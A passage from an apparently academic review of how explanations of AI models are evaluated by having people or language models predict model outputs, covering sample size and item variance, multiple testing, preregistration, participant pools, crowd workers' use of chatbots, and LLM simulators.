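Four hundred questions are too many for one person, but researchers can divide a large pool of items among participants. Suppose they write 240 items, split them into four sets of 60, and give each set to a quarter of each group. Each person still answers 60 items, but T is now divided by 240, and the number of people needed to detect a 5-point gain falls from 134 per group to about 74. Hase and Bansal instead gave everyone who worked on a dataset the same items. This prevented differences between items from distorting their comparisons, but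 they acknowledge that it reduced the information each test added and widened their margins of error.

The required numbers of people and items depend heavily on T, the standard deviation of the effect across items, which researchers seldom know in advance. If T were 5 points instead of 10, 30 items would be enough with about 119 people per group. A pilot can provide rough values, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used one to choose the size of their apartment-price study. But a pilot with ten items gives a poor estimate of T.

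Researchers can leave T out if they only want to know about the items they tested. A study with 30 fixed items could then detect a 5-point gain on those items with about 88 people per group. But most studies use a few dozen film reviews or trivia questions to draw conclusions about a model or a kind of explanation.

### Counting only people, or only items

Textbook sample-size calculations usually leave out the test items. They give 64 people per group for detecting a "medium" difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. With the values above and 60 items, half a standard deviation of people's scores is about 5 points. The full formula gives 134 people per group for that difference because it includes T, which the textbook calculation omits.

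*Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of a system that corrects people's misreadings of explanations, set its sample at 53 people per condition using a calculation that assumed a medium effect and considered only the number of people. It then analysed accuracy with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that can allow for variation between people and between items. The analysis could therefore account for variation between items, a source of error that the sample-size calculation had left out.

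*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) based its power analysis on the number of items instead. It compared automatic quality scores for explanations with people's ratings, using 25 or 30 explanations per dataset. This gave it an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 or more, which is large by the usual conventions. The paper argues that an automatic score has to track human judgement closely to replace it, so a weak correlation would be of little use. That is reasonable for its question, but it doesn't apply to simulation gains, where even a modest improvement could be worth having.

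Ignoring variation between items can also produce false positives, and adding people makes this worse. An explanation might help on some items and mislead on others, with an average effect of zero. If a researcher tests it on 30 items with 30 people per group and leaves T out of the analysis, then with the values above, the researcher will find a significant effect about 9% of the time instead of 5%. With 1,000 people per group, this rises to nearly 60%. The larger study measures the effect on its 30 items very precisely, and the researcher mistakes this for precision about items in general.

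Testing the same people before and after they see explanations requires fewer participants, because differences in their general ability cancel out. The 2P/N term in the formula is replaced by the variance in how much individuals improve, divided by N. The T/I term stays the same, so a before-and-after study needs just as many items to limit that source of error.

### How large an effect the published studies could detect

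Hase and Bansal calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling both people and items from their data, which is better than treating the 2,166 responses as independent. For LIME on film reviews, accuracy rose by 0.99 points with a 95% margin of ±9.58, so the standard error was about 4.9 points and the minimum detectable effect was about 14 points. If LIME really raised accuracy by 5 points, the study had about a 17% chance of detecting it.

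The study's other margins ranged from ±7.91 to ±13.25, which implies minimum detectable effects of about 11 to 19 points. The true minimums may be larger. Most conditions required only three complete tests, so many results probably rest on three or four people. Resampling draws only from these participants, and with so few it tends to understate how much people in general differ.

Combining all five methods gives a more precise estimate, though only of their average effect. The average change across the whole study, weighted by the number of responses, was about 3 points. If the ten combinations of method and dataset were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.3 to +6.4. But people working on the same dataset saw the same items, so the real interval is probably wider. The average also includes any effect of practice.

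Hong and Roth had 28 participants and 700 answers in each phase. If we treat the answers as independent and the two phases as having different participants, the standard error of their 2-point gain is 2.6 points. The 95% interval is roughly −3 to +7 points, which includes both a slight loss and a useful improvement.

That calculation is crude in two ways, which have opposite effects. The same people answered the same questions twice, so if few answers changed, the interval overstates the uncertainty of the gain. By the counts for each question type, people gave 15 more correct answers with explanations than without. This would be significant if fewer than about 58 of the 700 answers had switched between right and wrong. The published accuracies don't show how many did.

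However, the answers were not independent. All the follow-ups came from 50 original questions, so one unusually helpful explanation could improve several answers. The average participant also gave 25 answers in each phase, if each question had one answer per phase.

Hong and Roth acknowledge that their small sample limits the study's power to detect small effects. They nevertheless write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models. The human data are consistent with that conclusion, but almost as consistent with no improvement.

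Differences between the question types are even less certain. With 100 questions per type, the margin for each gain is about ±10 to ±14 points on the same crude assumptions, while the gains ranged from −2 to +6 points. Explanations appeared to help more on the four specific edits than on the questions that language models wrote freely, but the difference was only 4.3 points, with a margin of about ±10, so it could easily be due to chance.

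### Twenty tests of the same responses

Hase and Bansal published two tables of ten tests each, which divide the same responses in different ways, one by dataset and the other by type of test. LIME's average change is between 5 and 6 points in both because the underlying answers are the same. The second table can show where a gain occurred, but it doesn't provide independent support for the first.

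Two of the 20 tests had p-values below 0.05: 0.014 for LIME on the income data and 0.032 for Prototype on the counterfactual test. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true effect. With 20 tests and no true effects, we would expect one p-value below 0.05 on average. The chance of getting two or more would be about 26% if the tests were independent. The tables overlap, which changes that probability somewhat, but two significant results out of 20 are still weak evidence.

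The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here it gives 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and neither result passes. Neither would pass even if the correction covered only the ten tests in each result's own table, which would raise the threshold to 0.005.

This correction is strict, and applying it to a small study makes real effects even harder to find. The researchers could have avoided it for LIME by naming the income data in advance as their main test, since a p-value of 0.014 in a single planned test is fair evidence. But the paper presents LIME's result as one finding among many, so readers have no reason to treat it as the main test. Hase and Bansal advise caution because their margins of error are wide, though their abstract calls the evidence for LIME and Prototype "clear".

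### Why small studies exaggerate the effects they detect

In an imprecise study, only a large estimate can be significant. With the margin of error for LIME on film reviews, an estimate would have to exceed 9.58 points. If the true gain were 5 points, every significant gain would be at least 1.9 times the true gain, and the average significant gain would be about 12 points.

The same arithmetic applies to LIME's significant result on the income data, a gain of 11.25 points with a margin of ±8.83. If the true gain were 5 points, a study with that margin would find a significant gain about one time in five, and those gains would average 11.3 points, almost exactly what Hase and Bansal found. A true gain of 11 points could produce the same result. But it would be risky to assume an 11-point gain when choosing the sample size for a follow-up, because the new study would probably miss a true gain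 of 5.

Exaggerated findings spread when researchers mainly publish or emphasise their significant results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments. While 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large. Small samples were one cause, and researchers' considerable freedom in how they analysed their data was another. Nobody has repeated simulation studies on that scale, so we do not know how many of their results would replicate.

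### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A small study can miss a large effect, so a nonsignificant result from one is weak evidence that there is no effect. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* compared people's ratings of an AI agent after they received useful explanations, placebo explanations or none. The groups had 35, 32 and 29 members, and their satisfaction with the agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.851). A comparison of two groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The study could have missed a difference of 0.3, so it doesn't show that the groups were equally satisfied. The high p-value doesn't change this, because a p-value is not the probability that the effect is zero.

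The confidence interval is more informative. For LIME on film reviews, it runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the study rules out a 20-point gain but not a 10-point one. To argue that an explanation makes no practical difference, researchers need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decide on the smallest gain or loss that would matter, such as 5 points. They then test whether the effect is above −5 and whether it is below +5. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5, they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter.

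For LIME on film reviews, the 90% interval runs from about −7 to +9, so the study can't establish equivalence. Hong and Roth's study can't either, because its 90% interval runs from about −2 to +6 under the same crude assumptions as before. Their study also doesn't show that explanations help.

Establishing equivalence usually takes a larger study than detecting a gain of the same size. With the earlier values of P, T and R and 60 items, a study would need about 163 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect lies within 5 points of zero, if the true effect is zero. Detecting a 5-point gain took 134 people per group. The required size also depends on the limits chosen. A researcher who counts any effect under 15 points as negligible can claim equivalence from quite a small study.

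### How researchers choose and report sample sizes

Most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 papers, or 0.70% of those it examined, supported their explainability claims with human evidence. Some of the 128 didn't describe their participants, and many only asked people whether something was explainable.

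Studies that do test people often use few participants. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 121 user studies with between 3 and 680 participants. A few large studies raised the average to 95, and 81 studies had fewer than 100 participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 participants. It counted 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, only six of which listed sample size as a limitation.

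A small sample is sometimes enough. *Explanation Navigator* recruited nine people for its initial interviews and stopped because later interviews no longer revealed new kinds of misunderstanding. This is a sensible way to find out how people misread explanations, but nine people are too few to show how common each misreading is.

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, checked whether researchers justified their sample sizes in 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022. They accepted many kinds of reason, including a power analysis, a rule of thumb, a limited budget, or having reached the point where more participants added no new information. They found no justification in 194 of the 220 papers (88.2%). Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 had no reported power analysis. Only 11 of the 220 papers were described by their authors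 as preliminary or exploratory, so few could be excused from justifying their sample size on that ground.

The review also found that 150 papers (68.2%) drew conclusions about people or users in general, and that 127 of these had not justified their sample size. The standard was strict, since one broad statement anywhere in a paper's abstract, results, discussion or conclusion was enough for the paper to be counted, even if other passages were more careful. Peters and Carman would count "users prefer" as a general claim and "participants preferred" as a restricted one. Some of the 150 papers may therefore have been included largely because they used the present tense.

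Peters and Carman also argue that broader claims didn't come from larger studies. Among the quantitative papers, those with broad conclusions tended to have somewhat larger samples, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.061). They take this as a sign that many of the broad claims lacked support, which comes close to treating a nonsignificant result as showing no relationship. The difference became significant (p = 0.027) when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed. Their finding that most papers never explain their sample sizes is much more secure. It may even understate the problem, because they counted only participants and would have accepted a power analysis that ignored the number of test items.

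Many studies also leave out the statistics readers need to judge the results. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps and found that only 52.9% reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. That share includes studies that stated only whether a difference was significant, without giving figures. For the remaining 47.1%, readers can't tell whether an apparent benefit is larger than chance would produce.

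This makes it hard to summarise the evidence by counting results. Of the 47 studies in the review that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm. The figures total more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. Many of the studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect a real one, and some of the reported benefits may be due to chance. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages, since they don't reflect the size or consistency of the effects. The review deliberately included weak studies so that it could cover a wide range of tasks and images.

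A meta-analysis, which combines the estimates from many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones, would be better than counting the studies that found an effect. It could detect effects that each study was too small to find by itself. But every study must report its estimates and margins of error for this to work, and if researchers leave out their disappointing results, the combined estimate will be too high.

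### What preregistration can and cannot fix

Even a large study can mislead if researchers choose the analysis after seeing the results. In preregistration, they publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Vaccaro explains that this limits the effect of many small decisions, each defensible, that can turn a weak result into a significant one. Researchers can make such decisions without intending to cheat, because it is easy to find good reasons for the choice that produced the clearer result.

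Prediction studies involve many such decisions. In one condition of Hong and Roth's tests with language models as predictors, the gain was 4, 16 or 33 points depending on how refusals to predict were scored. Lage and colleagues kept only 367 of their 900 participants, and a different exclusion rule might have changed their results. Researchers can also group the data by dataset, type of test or kind of question. With preregistration, they have to make these choices before they know which ones favour their explanation. They should also preregister the number of people and items and a rule for when to stop recruiting, because otherwise they can keep adding participants until a result happens to become significant.

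Unplanned analyses are still useful if researchers label them as unplanned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they unexpectedly found that showing people a model's eight coefficients made them worse at predicting its output.

Preregistration also allows for pilots. Vaccaro describes staged plans that set rules in advance for responding to early results, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Such plans suit prediction studies because it's difficult to know beforehand whether a task will be too easy or too hard for an explanation to make a difference.

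According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Preregistration may reduce exaggeration, but researchers who preregister may also differ from those who don't, or study different questions.

Preregistration doesn't stop researchers from running many versions of a study and registering only the one that worked. Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose how many versions they piloted, but a dishonest researcher can lie about this. Preregistration also doesn't improve a poor design. A registered study with four people per condition is still too small, and one without a control group that repeats the test still can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of practice.

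Researchers are more tempted to search for a favourable version of an experiment when language models replace human participants, because each new version costs so little. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number pulls a language model's estimates towards it. The versions differed in the model, the wording of the instructions, the treatment of extreme answers and several other details. Some showed a strong pull towards the number, some no pull, and some a strong push away from it. A researcher who reported only a few of them could have supported any of the three conclusions.

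Some economists have questioned whether preregistration is useful for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because researchers can easily keep trying versions until one works. Vaccaro also argues that sharing code so that anyone can rerun the experiment isn't enough. Rerunning the published version shows whether the result repeats, but not how many other versions the researcher tried and left out. When a question has many reasonable versions, researchers can register them all in advance and report every result.

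## Who does the predicting: students, crowd workers, experts and language models

The results of even a very large study apply mainly to people like its participants. Developers usually intend explanations for engineers debugging a model, auditors looking for its faults or clinicians deciding whether to act on its output, but most of the prediction experiments described so far tested students or paid online workers. In newer studies, language models make some of the predictions. Researchers may use them to save money, or participants may use them without saying so.

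### Students, crowd workers and the intended users

Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers were bachelor's, master's and PhD students who read English at an advanced level. Eighteen gave themselves the top score for familiarity with language models, but only two reported in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. Most were interested in AI research, and they could ask questions during the study. They probably read more carefully than a typical user. Careful readers may also predict better without explanations, though, so these volunteers didn't necessarily gain more from them.

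The same explanation can help laypeople and experts by different amounts. Suppose a diagnostic model is right 90% of the time, a clinician 95% and a layperson 60%, with two possible answers and independent errors. By the agreement formula given earlier, a clinician who predicts that the model will give the clinician's own answer will be right on 86% of cases, and a layperson who does the same will be right on 58%. If an explanation contains medical facts that raise the layperson's own accuracy to 80%, the layperson's predictions will be right on 74% of cases, a gain of 16 percentage points. A clinician who already knew those facts gains nothing. Another explanation may help only the clinician, for example if it names an abnormal blood result that the layperson can't interpret.

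One task has been tried on both professionals and crowd workers, though in different forms. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which 11 data scientists used explanations to look for faults in a dataset. Four mentioned that someone had filled in missing values with an average. Chen, Johnson and colleagues asked crowd workers only whether this fault was present, and gave them 15 practice items and feedback. Workers who saw the same two kinds of explanation as the data scientists were right 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 41% for those who saw only the model's predictions. So laypeople can learn to use the explanations given to professionals to answer one well-defined question, but these results can't show whether a professional would think to ask it.

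### Instructions, pay and exclusions

Participants often receive guidance that ordinary users never get. Hong and Roth's instructions encouraged people to quote the explanation when justifying a prediction, and included sample answers that drew a conclusion about the follow-up question directly from a statement in the explanation. The instructions also described the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", although the model had written it about the original question. Participants who believed this description had good reason to rely too heavily on the explanation. Users without such instructions might ignore the explanations or treat them more warily.

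Pay affects how hard people try. Workers paid a flat fee earn more per hour by answering quickly, so a study may find no gain from an explanation that few participants read. A bonus for correct predictions gives workers a reason to read the explanation, but also a reason to ask a language model for help.

Researchers who recruit online usually remove people who don't seem to be trying, and this changes what they are estimating. Suppose 60% of the sample reads an explanation, which raises their accuracy from 70% to 80%. The other 40% guess throughout and score 50% with or without it. Across the whole sample, accuracy rises from 62% to 68%, a gain of 6 points. If the researchers remove the guessers, the gain is 10 points.

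The larger figure is a better estimate of the explanation's effect on people who read it. But a screening test can't easily distinguish people who didn't try from people who tried and failed to understand, and some real users will be in the second group. Lage and colleagues kept only about two-fifths of the workers they recruited, so their results apply to people who could already use if-then rules in the practice questions.

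Excluding people for low scores on the main test is worse, because it can create a gain where none exists. For example, suppose everyone in the control group scores 70%, while half of the explanation group are helped and score 85%, and the other half are confused and score 55%. The average gain is zero. If the researchers drop everyone below 60%, only the people who were helped remain in the explanation group, and the measured gain is 15 points. Lage and colleagues may have had a similar problem, because they removed people who took too long over a single answer even though response time was one of their main outcomes. If complicated rules made some people very slow, this exclusion hid part of the effect.

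It is safer to screen people before assigning them to groups, using questions that don't involve explanations. Researchers should also report the result for everyone they assigned, so that readers can see how much the exclusions changed the result.

### A narrow range of countries

Most participants in explainability studies also seem to come from a few rich countries. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. The most popular recruitment websites were Amazon's Mechanical Turk, used in 29.1% of the papers, and Prolific, used in 9.2%. Ninety-nine papers (48.1%) didn't report their participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) had only Western participants, 11 had a mixture and 9 had only non-Western participants. The United States appeared in 53 of them, compared with 13 for the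 United Kingdom.

Of the same 107 papers, 75 (70.1%) drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general, and 63 of those 75 had tested only Westerners. Peters and Carman counted a paper as making a broad claim even if it was more careful elsewhere, as they did in their earlier review of sample sizes. Studies with broad conclusions didn't have noticeably more diverse samples than studies with more careful conclusions. Only 20 papers had mixed or non-Western samples, though, so the review could have missed a moderate difference.

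Peters and Carman argue that culture could affect which explanations people want. In psychological studies, Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character or beliefs, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China gave more weight to social roles and circumstances. Nearly 89% of the papers they reviewed tested explanations based on a model's internal workings, and none compared these with explanations based on external factors such as the model's assigned task. They acknowledge that they found no study of whether the cultural difference carries over to AI.

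A preference for one kind of explanation may matter less for prediction than for satisfaction. Someone who would rather hear about a model's task can still learn from its feature weights that it relies more on income than on age. Differences in background knowledge seem a more direct threat to prediction studies, because many of the questions depend on such knowledge. Hong and Roth included questions about Dustin Hoffman's Oscars and American school lunches. People who know little about these topics could predict worse, or gain more from explanations that supply the missing facts.

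### When participants ask a language model

Peters and Carman recommend Prolific over Mechanical Turk, partly because earlier comparisons found its participants more diverse and more attentive. The platforms also differ greatly in how often participants use language models to write their responses. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found that the share of responses written this way ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The exact shares are uncertain because so few people were spread over several conditions. Xu and Malkin also tried asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste. These measures reduced the use of language models but didn't necessarily improve the data.

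In a prediction study, this changes what the researchers are measuring. If a share c of the participants pass the task to a language model, then:

measured gain = (1 − c) × people's gain + c × the language model's gain

Suppose explanations improve people's predictions by 2 points and a language model's by 10. If 10% of participants use the model to make their predictions, the study will measure a gain of 2.8 points. If 80% do, it will measure 8.4 points, and the researchers will report that as a human result. Recruiting more people from the same source won't help, because the study will still measure the mixture of human and model predictions, only more precisely. Answers from one language model also resemble each other, so 50 workers who all consult it provide little more information than one.

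If the task model is a public chatbot, participants can paste the test question into it and may receive the output they are supposed to predict. If many people do this in both the group with explanations and the group without, accuracy will be close to 100% in each, and even an excellent explanation will appear useless.

Researchers can't count on noticing when crowd workers submit answers generated by a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 said they had seen such responses. Most of the 44 recognised them by features of the writing, such as an AI-like style (63.6%), and only five used automated detectors. Some researchers rejected the submissions, but 13.6% kept them in the data with no special treatment. The other 56 researchers may have received no such answers or may have failed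 to spot them. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven surveys and found significantly more AI-generated responses in those conducted after 2022, when ChatGPT was released, than in earlier ones.

AI use is harder to detect when software completes the whole survey. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, built a test set from three real surveys. Existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance against AI agents that each imitated a particular kind of respondent throughout the survey. The agents still left behavioural traces, and combining several traces improved detection considerably. Xu and Malkin saw no participants using agents that operate a web browser, so the use of such agents may not yet have been common when they ran their surveys.

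All of this evidence comes from surveys with written answers. Many prediction studies collect only a click on "yes" or "no", which has no writing style to examine. Hong and Roth's participants had to justify every prediction in writing, which at least gives researchers text to check. Xu and Malkin suggest recording keystrokes, and Hase and Bansal avoided most of the problem by testing students in person. Most of the crowd experiments described earlier predate ChatGPT, so the problem mainly affects new studies and attempts to replicate the old ones.

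### Training an algorithm on what participants would see

Some researchers replace participants openly. Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed SimEvals, short for simulated evaluations, to help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. A SimEval has three steps:

1. The researchers create many examples of what a participant would see, each with the correct response. For forward simulation, an example consists of an input and its explanation, and the correct response is the task model's output.
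2. They train a machine-learning model, which they call the agent, to give the correct responses.
3. They test the agent on new examples and compare its accuracy with different kinds of explanation.

The agent is a small model trained for one task, so it has none of the general knowledge that a person or a chatbot has. If it does well with an explanation, the explanation must contain information relevant to the task.

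The table compares agents with people on three tasks. Agents in the first two tasks learned from 1,000 examples. In the third, each example contained 1,000 data points. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so its explanation is part of the model. The human figures for the first task come from Hase and Bansal, and those for the other two come from 20 crowd workers per condition.

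| Task | Explanation | Agent | People (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% (±8.8) |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% (±8.5) |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% (±6.9) |
| Say whether increasing a feature raises the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% (±12.4) |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% (±6.1) |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% (±7.2) |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% (±5.6) |
| Detect the missing-values fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% (±11.5) |
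| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% (±7.2) |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% (±5.4) |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% (±5.2) |

The explanations that helped the agents most also helped people most in all three tasks. But the first comparison is weaker than it looks because the agents and the people did different tasks. The agent saw an explanation of the input whose output it had to predict, whereas Hase and Bansal withheld such explanations in their forward test because they can reveal the output. Adding up LIME's weights can nearly reveal that output, which is probably why the agent was 99.8% accurate after only 32 examples. The human figures also match Hase and Bansal's results for all their income data, which combine the forward and counterfactual tests.

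The second task is better evidence, since Chen, Johnson and colleagues showed agents and people the same kind of material. Both scored far higher with LIME than in the other three conditions. Those three ranked in the opposite order for people and the agent, but the differences were too small to mean much. People who saw SHAP scored below 50%. They may have assumed that a positive SHAP score means that increasing the feature will increase the output, which is often false. An agent that learns from hundreds of correct responses will unlearn this misreading. However, workers with no explanations also scored below 50% in the third task, so the low score may have another cause.

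Chen, Johnson and colleagues intend SimEvals to inform human studies rather than replace them, and the results support that use. If a well-trained agent learns nothing from an explanation, the explanation is probably not worth testing on people, unless it relies on general knowledge that the agent lacks. If the agent does well, people may still find the explanation confusing. Seeing eight coefficients made participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study less accurate, although an agent could easily have used them to predict apartment prices.

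### Language models that solve the task themselves

A general-purpose language model can read the same instructions as a person and needs no special training, so it can replace participants in many more studies. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models to compare concept-based explanations, which describe patterns in a task model's internal activity and label each with related words. For example, a model that guesses people's professions might have a concept labelled "Dentistry, teeth, board-certified".

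The language model acting as the participant, called the simulator, first reads a description of the task. In most conditions, it then sees 20 texts with the task model's outputs, and in some it also sees which concepts matter for each class or text. Finally, it predicts the task model's outputs on 20 new texts without explanations. The task model is right on half of the texts. The simulators ranked the methods for finding concepts in much the same order across datasets and task models.

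The next year, Poché and different colleagues repeated and extended these experiments in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, with four newer simulators and two more kinds of explanation, highlighted words and written reasons. They found a broadly similar ranking, but the simulators often succeeded without using the explanations.

Their most informative test gave the simulator only the task description and class names, with no information about the task model. It still predicted more than 70% of the task model's outputs correctly on several datasets. Always giving the true label would have scored 50%, because the task model was right half the time. To reach 70%, a simulator that predicted all the correct outputs would also have to predict 40% of the mistakes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Ambiguous texts probably mislead both models in the same way.

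With explanations, three of the four simulators improved only slightly on average, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little when the class names were visible. Two methods both scored 71.2% on a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, although one described dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" and the other listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against "dentist". On IMDB film reviews, simulators gave the true label almost every time, whatever else they saw.

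The researchers also told the simulators to reproduce another classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree", which generally lowered the simulators' scores. People also tend to give their own answers, as earlier sections described, but language models may do so more because they are very good at the underlying tasks and may have seen the datasets during training.

*ConSim* tried to stop the simulator from classifying the text itself, instead of predicting the model's answer, by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1". The simulator then has to infer each label's meaning from the examples and explanations. To test this safeguard, Poché and colleagues added an explanation that merely names the class, so that "Class_0" comes with the concept "surgeon". It beat every real method, because the simulator could again classify the text itself once it had the label's meaning.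 Removing the exact class names from explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because words such as "scalpel" and "operating theatre" reveal the class just as well.

This is strong evidence against trusting rankings from such tests, but it doesn't show that simulators ignore explanations altogether. Explanations helped more on short texts that express similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could not easily find the answer themselves. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so they were far weaker than the best models now available. A stronger simulator might follow the instruction to imitate another model, but it might also solve the task more reliably, which would make it worse at predicting the task model's mistakes. Poché and colleagues recommend including many of those mistakes, using several simulators and choosing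 tasks that can't be solved from general knowledge.

### Five predictors, 18 models and 7,000 questions

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test of language models' written explanations, also without human participants. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on health, business, income and moral dilemmas. Each of 18 language models answered both cases in a pair and explained its first answer. Five language models, four of them among the 18, then predicted the second answer with and without the explanation.

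The main measure is the normalised gain introduced earlier, the gain in accuracy divided by the room left for improvement. For the model Gemma 3 4B, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%:

(81.2 − 70.4) / (100 − 70.4) = 10.8 / 29.6 = 36.5%

This was the highest of the 18 results. The lowest was 11.0%, for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B, whose explanations raised accuracy by only 3.8 points. All 18 gains were statistically significant.

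The averages hide large differences between topics. Normalised gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where every Gemma model's explanations made the predictors less accurate. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on these dilemmas was −30.4%. Perfect prediction was impossible because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that predictors achieved with its explanations.

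The size of the gain also depended on who was predicting. The last column is recalculated from the published accuracies.

| Predictor | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
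| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

Explanations helped the two strongest predictors least, even after allowing for their smaller room for improvement. One reason is that the weaker predictors expected the model to change its answer too often. When a model had kept its first answer, the three weaker predictors wrongly predicted a change 30% to 39% of the time without explanations, compared with 17% and 21% for the two stronger ones. Explanations reduced these errors for all five. Telling the predictors how often the model changes its answer might also have corrected some of them. Nobody knows how often people would make the same mistake, so it's hard to say which predictor in the table they would resemble.

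Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the normalised gain from the models' own. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 31.7% with borrowed explanations and 35.9% with their own. The difference was positive for every family of models, and Mayne and colleagues emphasise it as evidence that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. That inference is reasonable, but the difference is small. Most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply, either because the models make decisions in similar ways or because any sensible explanation clarifies the case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found the same pattern with step-by-step reasons.

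Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. This happened with 5% to 15% of explanations, with rates of 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they saw the explanation, so the explanation may not have caused every mistake. A model that answers inconsistently will also produce some of these failures by chance.

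### How closely language models match people

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to people and to two language models, which they call judges. With explanations, people's accuracy rose by 2 points. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5, gained about 31 points on average, and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, gained about 15. Much of the judges' gain came from refusing fewer items, because Hong and Roth scored refusals as wrong. People could not refuse, since they had to choose yes or no.

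The published results allow a fairer comparison. The table averages the judges' gains over all seven types of follow-up question and both kinds of explanation by GPT-4, the model that people also had to predict.

| | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as coin flips | Attempted items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 as judge | +30 points | +15 points | +2 points |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | +17 points | +9 points | +3 points |
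| People (no refusals allowed) | +2 points | +2 points | +2 points |

The figures are approximate because some rows of the published results show more correct answers than attempted items, which is impossible. Recalculating accuracy from the other columns lowers the judges' gains in the first two columns by one to three points. The last column probably understates the benefit, because explanations led the judges to attempt items that had been too hard for them without explanations. Treating refusals as coin flips is closest to what people had to do, and by that measure the judges still gained several times as much as people did. Part of this difference could be chance, since the margin of error for the human gain was roughly ±5 points.

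The judges also disagreed with people about individual questions. GPT-3.5 gave the same prediction as people on 60.1% of items without explanations and 59.1% with them. GPT-4.1's agreement with people, averaged over the seven question types, was 57% in both phases. With yes-or-no answers, two unrelated predictors would agree about half the time, and two fairly accurate predictors will agree fairly often even if they reason differently. If people are right on 61% of items and a judge on 80%, with independent errors, they will agree on 57%. The observed agreement is therefore little evidence that the judges shared people's reasoning or made the same mistakes. On the "if" questions designed to reverse the model's answer, GPT-3.5 agreed with people only 35% of the time without explanations and 30% with them.

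Language models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 would probably predict the task model better, but that wouldn't make them better substitutes for people. If a language model is right on 90% of items and people are right on 61%, the two must disagree on at least 29%. To stand in for people, a language model has to get the same items wrong as they do, and a more capable model may be less likely to do that.

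### What would justify a substitute

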